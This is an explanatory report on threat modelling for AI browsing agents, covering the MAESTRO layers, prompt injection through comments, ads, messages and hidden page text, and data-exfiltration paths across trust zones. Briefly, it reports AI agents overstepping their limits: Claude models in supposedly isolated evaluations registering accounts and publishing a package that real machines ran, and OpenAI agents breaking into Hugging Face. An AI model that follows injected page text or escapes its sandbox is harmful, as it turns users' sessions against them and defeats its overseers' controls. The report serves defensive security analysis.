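# Threat modelling for AI browsing agents: layers, initial access and post-exploitation

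## What is a browsing agent, and why does it need its own threat model?

A browsing agent is a system in which a language model reads web pages and then clicks, types and navigates to complete a task for its user. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, a browsing agent takes actions itself, often inside accounts where the user is already logged in. A wrong choice can therefore send a message or move money before anyone has checked it. An agentic browser is a web browser with such an agent built in or added as an extension.

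Threat modelling means writing down who might attack a system, how they could get in, what they could do there and what would stop them, ideally before an attack happens. This is harder than usual for browsing agents because they read text written by strangers while they can act with the user's authority.

### How the agent works

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a printing company. The ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, opens the printer's billing page and passes its content to the model together with the owner's request. The model answers with one action in a fixed format, such as a click on the latest invoice. The harness parses the answer, performs the click and passes the resulting page back to the model, which picks the next action. This continues through the bank's website until the payment has gone out. *The Hidden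 Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) calls this a sense-plan-act loop. The model chooses from a few simple actions, such as going to an address, extracting content, typing into a field or submitting a form.

The model does not act on the web directly. It produces text that names an action, and the harness either carries out the action or refuses, which makes the harness a natural place for rules that the model cannot override. The model's context is all the input it has when it chooses an action. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence for browsing agents, describes the context as including the system's and the user's instructions as well as past observations and actions. The text of the printer's page may therefore still be in the context when the agent reaches the bank.

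Harnesses show pages to models in three main forms:

- **Page code.** The browser turns a page's HTML into a tree of elements, the Document Object Model (DOM), and the harness extracts text, links and buttons from it. Mudryi and colleagues found this to be the most common method in 2025.
- **Accessibility snapshot.** This is a shorter outline built from the same tree, similar to what a screen reader uses. It lists elements by role and name and gives them references. A payment page might contain a button named "Submit" with the reference e12, and the model can then ask for a click on e12.
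- **Screenshot.** The model gets a picture of the page, has to find the button in it, and names a position on the screen.

Some browsing agents read a page's code, some use screenshots, and some combine the two. The choice affects what an attacker can try. Page code can contain text that the browser never displays, so an agent may read sentences that its user cannot see. A screenshot leaves such text out, but an attacker can still mislead the agent through the image. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack called WebInject, which computes small changes to a page's appearance that steer the agent towards the attacker's task. WebInject needs access to the agent's internals, which an outsider attacking a commercial product would not normally have.

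### Whose browser, and what the products may do

A hosted browser runs on the vendor's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that keeps its own cookies and sign-ins, takes nothing from the user's personal browser, and continues working after the user closes their laptop. Other agents run in the user's own browser. Claude in Chrome does this as an extension, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions it needs, including clicking and typing, switching between tabs, and downloading files.

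The difference matters mainly because it affects which accounts the agent can reach. An agent in the user's own browser starts with access to the accounts the user is already signed in to. A hosted browser starts with none, and the user adds them one by one, but sign-ins persist between tasks, so the gap narrows with use. Some designs are mixed. The browser inside ChatGPT's desktop app runs on the user's machine but keeps separate data, and OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* points users to a Chrome extension when a task needs their existing logins.

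By December 2026 these agents were ordinary consumer products. Google's auto browse, which uses the Gemini model in Chrome, can fill shopping carts, book travel and draft messages. It had just reached the company's cheaper AI Plus subscription in the US and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). On December 2 OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts a user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They also start work unasked. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a price drop on a television the user bought weeks ago and requests a refund once the user approves.

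Since October, ChatGPT's Chrome extension has been able to send messages, fill in forms and download files in the user's open tabs (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). Microsoft's Copilot Cowork works in a hidden tab of the user's own Edge browser with the user's sign-ins, but it is off until an administrator enables it (Nopanen, 2026, *Copilot Cowork browser use*). Perplexity still offers its agentic browser, Comet, but Cubbins (2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*) reported in September that browser control now requires paid credits. ChatGPT Atlas, which appears in much of the security research, is no longer current. OpenAI scheduled its closure for August 9, 2026 and moved its agent functions into the ChatGPT app (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*).

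Vendors build in human checks before some actions. OpenAI designed its cloud browser to ask before a payment or booking and, by default, before opening a new website. Claude's side panel starts in a more permissive mode, in which Claude works continuously and pauses only when its own review finds that something needs approval. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says Gemini may hand the last step of a financial transaction back to the user and "aims to" ask before sending a communication or submitting a form. The same page warns that these safeguards guarantee nothing and that the user is responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases. It seems right to treat these confirmations as controls that sometimes fail and that depend on the user reading the request.

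### Sessions and the same-origin policy

When the firm's owner logs in to the bank, the bank's server gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and attaches to later requests to that site. The server recognises the cookie and treats each request as the owner's. This logged-in state is called a session, and it ends when it times out or the owner logs out. An agent working in that browser inherits the session, so the server receives the same cookie whether the owner or the agent makes the request.

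This is why hiding passwords from the model gives only limited protection. OpenAI's cloud browser has a sign-in form that hides its contents from the model, and Google's password manager signs in to sites without sharing the password with Gemini. Both measures keep an attacker from learning the password through the model, but an attacker who can steer the agent while the session is open doesn't need the password.

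Browsers have long kept websites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one origin from reading another origin's data. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme, host name and port. In an example from Wang and colleagues, `www.example.com/dir/page.html` and `www.example.com/dir/page2.html`, both loaded over http on port 80, share an origin because the path after the host name does not count. The address `example.com/dir/page.html` has a different origin because its host name lacks the "www.", even if the same company runs both sites.

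In practice, a malicious site open in one tab cannot read or change a bank's page in another tab, or access the bank's cookies. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) notes that this normally holds even when the malicious page embeds the bank's page in a frame.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts. A person may still copy a figure from one tab and paste it into another, because the person chose to do so. A browsing agent moves data in much the same way, by reading one page and typing into the next, but software makes the choice. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026 and concluded that in several of them the same-origin policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

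### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is content from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model through its normal input, as when a visitor to a shop's support chatbot tells it to ignore the shop's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where the agent will later read it, and never needs to contact the agent. Indirect injection is the main worry with browsing agents because the user is usually the victim.

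Almost anything on a page can carry the text. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an advertisement on a shopping site that makes the agent buy something with a saved payment method. They also cite a demonstration on a real product, where researchers used instructions in Reddit comments to extract a user's data from logged-in sessions. In the invoice task, the text might be in a comment on the billing page and tell the agent to pay a different account.

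A language model can't reliably ignore instructions in a web page because they arrive through the same channel as its legitimate instructions. The harness joins the system's instructions, the owner's request and the page into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model computes its answer from all of it. With a database, a programmer can send the command and the user's data through separate channels, and the database will not execute the data. Developers can put markers around the page text and train the model to give that text less authority. However, the markers are tokens too, and even training that creates a strong tendency can't guarantee the model's behaviour.

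The agent's tasks also make it harder to separate instructions from data. To pay an invoice, the agent has to act on what the page says, such as the amount, the due date and perhaps which reference number to enter. Whether a sentence is a legitimate instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the agent often can't tell either from the wording alone.

An agent's design can add to the risk of prompt injection. Mudryi and colleagues found that Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, placed website text at the end of the prompt, where models tend to pay more attention than they do to the middle. That choice is easy to change, but injection in general is harder to prevent. Zverev and colleagues note that most defences in use are probabilistic, so they lower the chance of a successful injection without excluding it, and that attackers who adapt to them have repeatedly got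 through. Firmer defences use the harness to restrict what the model can read or do, in case it is fooled.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model names the assets to protect, the attackers, their entry points, the consequences of a successful attack, and the controls that prevent or limit it. For the invoice task, the assets include the money in the account, the session with the bank and the firm's correspondence. One plausible attacker is someone who can post a comment on the billing page. The entry points are whatever the agent reads, plus any flaws in the harness. A successful attack could send a payment to the wrong account or leak bank statements. Controls might include a confirmation before each payment and a short list of permitted websites.

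A threat model needs to state its assumptions, because its conclusions depend on them. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the agentic browser and watch its responses, but does not know its system prompt or the model's parameters. Zverev and colleagues exclude attacks on the browser or the website itself, arguing that mature defences against these exist. That seems reasonable for a research paper, but a company running an outdated browser could not safely exclude them.

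Mudryi and colleagues also divide attacks by phase. In initial access, an attacker gains a foothold in the agent. Post-exploitation is everything the attacker does afterwards, such as stealing data, persisting or spreading. The two phases may not always be clearly separate, because a single injected sentence can accomplish both.

### The paper of May 2025

Mudryi and colleagues set out to produce what they describe as the first end-to-end threat model for browsing agents. They asked whether the architecture of these agents, apart from bugs in any one product, makes them vulnerable, how each component contributes, and how far existing defences help. Their test case was Browser Use, whose code they could read. It had more than 60,000 stars on its public repository and led their comparison on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, with a success rate of 89.1%.

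The main commercial agents of the time, such as OpenAI's Operator, were closed source. The paper's account of how they work is therefore inferred from publications and demonstrations, as is its expectation that flaws in Browser Use would also affect them.

The paper criticises earlier threat models for concentrating on attacks against the machine-learning model itself: poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, and adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to cause an error. Even when the model is intact, ordinary text on a web page may be enough to make a browsing agent carry out an unauthorised task or give away credentials. The paper directs this criticism at methods based on STRIDE, a checklist of threat types. That is a little unfair to STRIDE itself, which comes from general software security and covers threats such as spoofing and information disclosure. The criticism applies better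 to how people had used such methods for AI.

The best support for the argument is the most severe flaw that Mudryi and two colleagues found in Browser Use, which they scored at 9.3 out of 10. It was a mistake in the few lines of code that check whether a web address belongs to a permitted domain, and it defeated the software's only domain restriction. Because the flaw had nothing to do with machine learning, a threat model centred on the neural network would have had no place for it. The researchers instead built theirs on MAESTRO, a framework that divides an AI agent into seven layers, only one of which is the model.

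## Which layers make up the agent, and what can go wrong in each?

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) comes from Ken Huang, who co-chairs the AI safety working groups of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) reviewed six older methods, including STRIDE, and argued that none was well suited to agents that behave unpredictably and interact with other agents. MAESTRO instead starts from the system's architecture. An analyst assigns the system's parts to the seven layers, works through a list of threats for each, and looks for attacks that cross between layers. The analyst then ranks the results by likelihood and impact, plans defences, and keeps updating the model once the system is running.

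A layer is one functional part of the agent's stack, such as the model or the hosting. Six of the seven layers sit on top of one another. The seventh, security and compliance, spans the other six because its controls have to work at every level.

### The parts of a browsing agent

Huang defined the layers for all kinds of AI agents, and Mudryi and colleagues assigned the parts of a browsing agent to them. The table below shows their mapping and the number of threats that Appendix A of their paper lists for each layer.

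| Layer | Parts of a browsing agent | Threats listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model that reasons and plans, the component that processes screenshots, any model that indexes text for search | 5 (1 critical, 1 high, 3 medium) |
| 2. Data operations | Page code, screenshots, extracted text, cookies and other browser storage, a searchable store of saved passages | 5 (1 critical, 3 medium, 1 low) |
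| 3. Agent frameworks | Prompt templates, the loop of reading, planning and acting, the list of available tools | 5 (3 high, 1 medium, 1 low) |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Browser instances, containers, sandbox settings, processors, network proxies | 5 (2 high, 2 medium, 1 low) |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Records of navigation and actions, token counts, screenshots, console logs | 3 (1 critical, 1 high, 1 medium) |
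| 6. Security and compliance | Credential stores, lists of allowed and blocked domains, rate limits, content filters | 3 (1 critical, 2 high) |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Other agents, protocols for calling tools and exchanging messages, shared knowledge bases | 6 (2 critical, 1 high, 3 medium) |

That makes 32 threats: 6 critical, 10 high, 13 medium and 3 low. (The paper prints the layer 5 table twice, the second time under a layer 4 caption, so a quick count gives 35.)

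The mapping fits hosted agents best, because layer 4 covers the containers (isolated packages of software) and pools of processors that a vendor uses to run many browsers. For an extension in the user's own browser, layer 4 is mostly the user's computer. The two sources also define layer 7 differently. Huang describes it as a marketplace where agents meet users and business applications, with threats such as fake ratings, while the browsing-agent paper mainly uses it for agents working together.

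### Threats to the model and its data

Prompt injection is the critical threat in layer 1. Oddly, the appendix illustrates it with a direct injection. A message in the user's own channel instructs the agent to drop its rules, open a login page on the attacker's site and enter a saved password. The model then produces a navigation action followed by a typing action. An indirect injection appears under jailbreaking, which the paper rates high. In that example, hidden text on a web page imitates a system message and contains a request for the model to reveal its reasoning. The model's answer discloses the agent's tools and security rules, which help the attacker plan a better attack. The two entries overlap because both describe prompt injection.

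The critical threat in layer 2 is DOM poisoning, in which an attacker changes the page before the agent reads it. In the paper's example, a network attacker rewrites a login form so that the password goes to a different server. The model may make no mistake, since it fills in what looks like the correct form on the correct site. In the invoice task from the previous section, the attacker could replace the printer's account number. On most sites, an attacker is more likely to change the page by injecting a script than by intercepting network traffic, because encrypted connections normally stop outsiders from rewriting pages in transit.

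Clickjacking, rated medium, exploits differences between a page's code and its screenshot. For example, the code contains a harmless "Next" button, but an overlay makes the screenshot show a button for accepting terms. An agent that combines both views may agree to a subscription its user didn't want.

### Threats to the framework and the hosting

Tool misuse, rated high, means that the model calls an allowed tool with harmful arguments. In the appendix, the agent uses its typing tool to enter a script into a web application instead of a search query. This request passes the checks of a simple harness, which verifies that the tool is permitted and the request has the right format. A list of permitted tools therefore limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but not their targets. For example, an agent allowed to type into a bank's payment form could enter the wrong account number.

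The tool list can also change. In an example the paper rates medium, an untrusted plugin adds a tool that runs operating-system commands, and the model discovers and starts using it.

An exposed debugging port is one of the threats in layer 4. Chrome's debugging interface lets developers inspect and control the browser from another program. If an operator leaves the port reachable from outside, a stranger can take over the live session without interacting with the model. In the paper's example, an outsider captures screenshots of the QR codes used for two-factor login. The threat is rated low, presumably because such exposure is uncommon.

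The paper gives a badly configured sandbox a rating of "high". A sandbox restricts which files and system functions the browser can use, and operators often loosen it to get graphics acceleration working. In the paper's example, the agent clicks a PDF, the loose rules let a separate viewer start, and that viewer can read secrets in the user's home folder.

### Threats to logs and credentials

Developers need records of what an agent saw and did, if only to investigate attacks, but those records can contain whatever was on the screen. In the critical layer 5 example, the agent fills in a card number on a banking site, the monitoring system saves a screenshot for later replay, and every engineer with access to the dashboard can see the number. This can happen without anyone attacking the agent. Removing passwords from the text log would not help, because the number is in the screenshot.

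An attacker can also use the logs to hide. A hostile page can generate thousands of console errors per second, which the agent records until they overload the logging system and other alerts stop arriving. The paper rates this threat as high. It rates false records as medium, such as when a compromised agent logs every action as successful.

The critical threat in layer 6 is theft of the credential store. Mudryi and colleagues note that these stores are often plain files inside the browser's container, so a single escape from the browser can expose all of them. An overly broad permission may also let a plugin download the store and reuse saved banking cookies.

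### Threats from other agents

Layer 7 has the most entries, two of them critical. In the first, an attacker registers a rogue research agent on a hub where agents find collaborators. The other agents treat it as a trusted peer, and it collects every page snapshot they share. In the second, instruction leakage, an agent in debug mode includes its hidden prompt in messages to other agents, which then log it openly.

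Privilege escalation through delegation, rated high, is perhaps the most instructive threat. A data-entry agent has no access to payroll records, so it passes the request to an archiving agent that holds the human resources department's credentials. The archiving agent downloads the file, which leaks salaries. Each agent may be following its own rules, but the second fails to check what the first was allowed to request before acting with its own authority.

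The three remaining threats are all rated medium. Ten colluding agents can together make 10,000 fraudulent ad visits per hour while each stays under a click limit. A false entry in a shared knowledge base can lead dozens of agents to adopt the same bad password. Two agents can keep asking each other for help until they reach a spending cap. A firm that runs one agent in one browser has little to worry about in this layer, apart from any outside tools it connects.

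### How one string could pass through every layer

Mudryi and colleagues argue that an attack can cascade through the whole stack. Suppose the malicious string is a comment on the printer's billing page:

1. The harness extracts the comment with the rest of the page (layer 2).
2. The comment enters the model's context and overrides its constraints (layer 1).
3. The agent framework turns the model's answer into harmful tool calls (layer 3).
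4. The browser executes the calls, which might also exploit a weak sandbox, change session cookies or open a debugging port (layer 4).
5. False or excessive records hide what happened (layer 5).
6. Stolen cookies or keys defeat the security controls (layer 6).
7. The hijacked agent passes false information or new tasks to other agents (layer 7).

The string could also start in layer 7, for instance in a memory that several agents share.

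The team's own experiment supports part of this chain, from page to model to tool call, and the resulting loss of credentials. They had an agent built on Browser Use and OpenAI's GPT-4o read issues in a public code repository. Text in one issue replaced that task with an instruction to send the agent's stored test credentials to a site the researchers controlled, and the agent sent them. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate, so the experiment shows that the attack can work, but not how often.

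The other links are supported only by argument. The experiment required the browser just to navigate and submit text, which are ordinary actions. It did not show an injected string breaking a sandbox, altering a cookie, opening a debugging port, falsifying a log or spreading to a second agent.

Some of these steps would need more than a hijacked model. A browser normally opens a debugging port only if it is started with that setting, so an agent that can only click, type and navigate has no obvious way to open one. The harness usually writes the logs, so the model would find them hard to falsify, although a hostile page could still flood them with entries. The risk is much greater if the agent can also run system commands.

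In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) used their scanner, TITO, to examine the code of such an agent, a representative assistant that could run commands, read and write files, browse, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and 9 threats. User input reached the model without validation, and the model's output reached the tools without a permission check, so an injection could give an attacker something close to a logged-in command line. This makes the middle of the cascade more plausible, but the study did not carry out the attack.

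Bad data has also led a real agent to harm outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic reported incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from security evaluations that were supposed to be isolated. Huang (2026), in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, traces one of them across three layers. A fictional setup document named a software package that did not exist (layer 2). The agent decided to create the package, obtained an email address and phone verification, and registered an account to publish it (layer 3). Fifteen real machines then ran the malicious package (layer 7). This was not a browsing agent, and no attacker had planted the document, but the case shows that misleading text can have effects well beyond the system that reads it.

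### Does the scheme work?

The layers are useful mainly because they make an analyst look at parts of the agent that are easy to forget. For example, the observability layer leads an analyst to ask who can open the agent's saved screenshots and whether a web page can overload the alerting system. Someone thinking only about prompt injection would probably miss both questions.

The threat lists are less complete than the layers. The mapping puts lists of permitted domains in layer 6, but the appendix has no entry for a faulty domain check. An analyst who used the appendix as a checklist would miss this flaw, which was the most severe one the same team found in Browser Use.

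The appendix also mixes attacks with reliability faults. In at least five of the 32 entries, the paper's example involves no attacker:

- A model ranks one brand of laptop too highly because of bias in its training data.
- A software bug returns an empty page, and the model invents a button to click.
- An agent keeps clicking a disabled button until it uses up its token quota.
- A morning rush of tasks crashes the browser fleet.
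- Two agents call each other in a loop.

These are real problems, but they need a different kind of analysis. Testing can show how often a fault occurs in normal use. That rate is a poor guide to the risk of attack, because an attacker will look for the rare input that causes the failure and use it repeatedly. The boundary between faults and attacks isn't always sharp, since an attacker could deliberately build a page that traps an agent in a loop. Still, it would help to mark which entries assume an adversary. In their survey *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) similarly separate flaws within the agent, attacks by outsiders, and threats that arise as the agent interacts with tools and other agents.

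The severity ratings are also hard to use. Mudryi and colleagues base each rating on the estimated likelihood of successful exploitation in a typical browsing agent and the size of the potential impact, but they publish only the rating, not the two estimates. They rate an escape from a container, which could give an attacker control of a whole cluster, as medium, and an agent stuck in a loop as high. That may be reasonable if loops are common and escapes are rare, but readers can't check without the estimates. Other ratings seem inconsistent. Revealing an agent's security rules to an attacker's web page comes under a high-rated threat, while leaking the agent's prompt to other agents is rated critical.

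The paper says it avoids a standard scoring system because the same broad threat can score very differently depending on how an attacker carries it out in a given deployment. For the same reason, the paper's labels shouldn't be copied into a real assessment. An exposed debugging port may be a low risk for browsing agents in general, but it is a serious one for a company that has just found its own port open to the internet. MAESTRO offers little help with rating risks, because Huang's original text tells analysts to use a risk matrix but doesn't provide one.

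### Disagreement about the layers

People who use MAESTRO put the same threat in different layers. Huang's original framework lists tool misuse under layer 7, whereas Mudryi and colleagues put it in layer 3. Prompt injection is in none of Huang's seven lists and appears only in a later section on types of agent, as a risk of chatbots that accept unrestricted input. Mudryi and colleagues assign it to layer 1. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), a guide by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, describes an airline's website injecting instructions into a booking agent and places this attack in layer 7. The guide also treats excessive permissions as a layer 6 problem in one passage and a layer 4 problem in another.

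This does little harm if the aim is to find threats, since a threat in the wrong layer is still on the list. It matters more when a company uses the layers to divide work between teams or to compare two assessments, and clear rules would help. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, assigns a threat to layer 1 only if it depends on how the foundation model behaves, so an injection that fools the model belongs there but a rewritten payment form does not. If an attacker changes the description of a tool, the layer depends on which object the change affects.

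Even consistent labels may not reveal the cause of an incident. Huang's 2026 analysis compares Anthropic's incidents with one from the same month in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both cases involve all seven layers, but Huang attributes Anthropic's incidents mainly to a configuration error and the Hugging Face break-in to models that deliberately looked for a way out.

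Checking each layer separately can also miss the problem. In Anthropic's case, the evaluation prompt told the model it had no internet access, but the container was connected. Separate reviews of the infrastructure and the prompt would have found a misconfigured container and a false sentence, neither of which looks serious until they are considered together. For a browsing agent, the equivalent might be a prompt that forbids visiting other websites while the harness allows it.

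### Revisions and alternatives

MAESTRO's seven layers have not changed since 2025, although the Cloud Security Alliance has now officially adopted the framework. Leath and Huang wrote in February 2026 that the Alliance was developing it further and that users were finding places where it needs more detail. Most additions so far have come as separate documents. One open playbook combines MAESTRO with the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. The playbook's *Overview* replaces Huang's six steps with ten phases. Its *Threat Taxonomy* adds twelve "blindspot" threats, most of which it assigns to more than one layer. In one, so much hostile text fills the context that the model loses track of its legitimate instructions. In another, a tool's description changes after the user has approved it.

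MAESTRO also has no automated threat detection, according to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which presents a threat-intelligence platform for the tools that agents connect to. The paper calls MAESTRO's division into layers useful but notes that it works at the level of system design. TITO provides some automated detection, but only for layers 1 to 3, where problems are visible in the code. Leath and Huang say that the other four layers will also require information from running systems.

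*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than thirty attack techniques by type rather than by layer. The types are manipulated input, compromised models, attacks on systems and privacy, and flaws in the protocols that agents use to communicate. This avoids arguments about layers, but it gives an analyst less help in finding the part of a product that needs fixing.

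In *MATRA* (2026), the people responsible for a system first decide which outcomes would hurt the business most. The analyst then draws an attack tree for each outcome, a diagram of the different ways to reach it, before estimating the risk. For the invoice task, the top of one tree would be a payment to the wrong account. This seems a better way to set priorities than a general severity label. According to *MATRA*, however, a tree can only be as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the threat catalogues behind it. A list like Appendix A is therefore still useful as a source of ideas.

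Bishop Fox recommends using MAESTRO together with STRIDE, but considers STRIDE sufficient for an agent that only looks things up in an internal database. Once the agent uses outside services, MAESTRO's layers help to find threats that a conventional review might overlook. For a full company deployment, Bishop Fox also adds to the diagram the people and systems that might cause harm and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. Mudryi and colleagues' table of layers shows where an agent can fail but includes neither of these, so an analyst still has to decide who could cause the failure and what access they would need.

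## Who is the attacker, and which parts are trusted?

Security researchers usually describe attackers by what they control. *Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security* (Akhawe, Barth and colleagues, 2010) starts with an attacker who runs malicious websites, then moves to stronger attackers who can also control the network or exploit sites that display content from their users.

Browsing agents change what an attacker can do from each position, because an attacker who can only write text may now be able to cause actions. The table below ranks six attackers roughly from least to most control in an ordinary browser, and shows what further control an agent can give them.

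| The attacker controls | Reach in an ordinary browser | What a browsing agent can add |
|---|---|---|
| A comment on a trusted site | People who read the page | The user's account there, and other sites open to the agent |
| A link or message sent to the user | Whoever opens it | The same, plus private messages stored next to it |
| An embedded frame or advertisement | Its own frame | The surrounding page, and other sites open to the agent |
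| A whole website | Its own pages | Other sites open to the agent |
| The network | The timing and destination of encrypted traffic | Clues to the user's request, or control of the agent if the attacker sits between harness and model |
| A browser extension | Every page its permissions cover | Fairly little, since it can already read those pages |

### Attackers who supply content

The commenter is the attacker who gains the most from the agent. In *WebTrap* (2026), this attacker can write text only in the parts of a site open to users, and only before the task starts. The attacker knows what kind of task to expect but not the user's request, and cannot query the agent or find out which model it uses.

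Websites normally protect readers by removing code from what users post. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that an injected instruction is plain text, so it passes this filter, and the agent may then carry it out with the user's authority. An attacker who posts a comment also doesn't have to lure anyone to a suspicious site. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Google's Chrome team prioritises social media posts and advertisements in its automated attack tests because they reach many people.

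An attacker who sends the user a message controls about as much text as one who posts a comment, but the message arrives inside the user's account. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security consultancy Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes a test of this with a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and passed them to the attacker. The same-origin policy could not have separated the hostile text from the private data, because both were on the same site. Iqbal also cites a case in which crafted links made a deployed agent leak email and calendar data.

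A frame can run its own code, but the browser keeps that code away from the surrounding page. Whether the frame's text reaches the agent depends on the product. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's early 2026 tests, ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude and Comet read frames from other origins, while the assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox apparently did not.

The attacker in *AdInject* (2025) starts with only a static advertisement and doesn't know what the user wants. If the agent clicks the ad, it opens the attacker's own page, where the attacker has a website owner's control over everything the agent sees.

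Third-party scripts complicate the ranking, because a script that runs directly in the page has much more power than a frame. Iqbal therefore counts only attacks that need the agent. Attacks in which the attacker's own script can already read the page and send off its contents are older than agents, and an agent adds little to them. Whether an attack needs the agent seems a useful test for any threat model of a browsing agent, provided that someone else is dealing with the older attacks.

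A benign script can still add hostile text to a page, for example by displaying a promotional note that an attacker wrote. The browser then treats the note as the site's own. Across 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that the browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. An agent that filters out frames loaded from unrelated origins, as Chrome's does, would still read these elements.

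A website owner controls all of this at once. In *SecureWebArena* (2025), the attacker can change a site's structure, styling and text, and show pop-ups that look like system notices, but cannot alter the address bar, the browser's settings or the agent's system prompt. Controlling the whole page probably helps the attacker. Wang and colleagues tested the agentic browser BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 and manually written injections. Private data leaked in 81% to 100% of runs on forms the attacker owned, compared with 3% to 42% on Reddit pages where the attacker could only post. This isn't a clean comparison, because filling in a form already means handing over data. The gap also disappeared with some other agents.

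A site's owner may not need to inject instructions, because the agent may carry out its user's own request on a fraudulent site. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart store. In some runs, Comet entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

### Attackers on the network and in the browser

Some attackers can only watch the network and cannot steer the agent. Encryption hides the contents of web traffic from them, but not its pattern. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) considers an eavesdropper who uses traffic patterns to identify which agent a person is using. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025), the eavesdropper uses the domains an agent visits to infer the user's request and personal traits that recur across sessions.

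An attacker between the harness and the model has far more power. Many agents send their requests through a router, a service that gives access to several model providers through one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it can replace the model's answer without the agent detecting the change. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in use that could alter tool calls or steal secrets. Most of this research concerns coding agents, but a company that connects a browsing agent to a router takes the same risk.

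A malicious extension runs inside the browser, where web traffic has already been decrypted. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) examined 29 AI-themed extensions, including a supposed email assistant that used its permissions to take data from trusted web applications. Such an extension can steal data without an agent, but one that can rewrite pages could also mislead an agent that reads them.

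### The four trust zones

What an attacker controls determines where an attack starts. To find out how far it can go, an analyst has to follow the data. Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser into four trust zones, parts of the system whose data should not pass to another part without a check:

- **Chat context:** the conversation and the parts of the agent that run on the user's side.
- **Third-party servers:** mainly the language model, if another company hosts it.
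- **Browsing origins:** the websites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data.
- **External network:** the rest of the internet, including attackers' websites and documents.

The agent's tools move data between these zones. Trail of Bits names four kinds of violation:

- **INJECTION:** untrusted data enters the chat, for example from a web page or a PDF.
- **CTX_IN** ("context in"): private data enters the chat from a website or the browsing history. If another company hosts the model, that company receives the data too.
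- **REV_CTX_IN** ("reverse context in"): data from the chat changes something in a browsing origin, for example by logging the user in.
- **CTX_OUT** ("context out"): data from the chat leaves in a request to the outside.

"Violation" is a strong word for some of these, because most useful tasks require at least one such transfer. For example, an agent can't pay an invoice without reading the bank's page, which is a CTX_IN transfer. The danger comes mainly from combining these transfers.

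Suppose an attacker posts a comment on the printing company's billing page. With INJECTION alone, the comment might make the agent tell the firm's owner that the printer has closed for the week. This is a nuisance. (In Trail of Bits' own test, a planted document made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon.)

If the agent can also open web addresses, the comment can make it put text from the chat into a request to the attacker's server. This adds CTX_OUT, and the attacker learns whatever the owner has told the agent. If the agent can also open the bank's website in the owner's session, it can fetch the account balance first and send that too. This adds CTX_IN, which turns the attack from a nuisance into theft. The attacker still controls only one comment, and the agent uses its own tools to fetch and send the data. Trail of Bits carried out this combination against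 real products, which automatically reused the user's cookies when the agent requested a page.

REV_CTX_IN leads to a different kind of harm. In another test, a malicious page made the agent open a login link that signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own.

The scheme suggests that removing any one of the three transfers would prevent the theft, but CTX_OUT is hard to remove completely because Trail of Bits also counts indirect requests as CTX_OUT. Its researchers leaked data through an ordinary web search. They did not name the products they tested, because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. They also did not publish success rates, so the tests show which paths exist but not how common they are.

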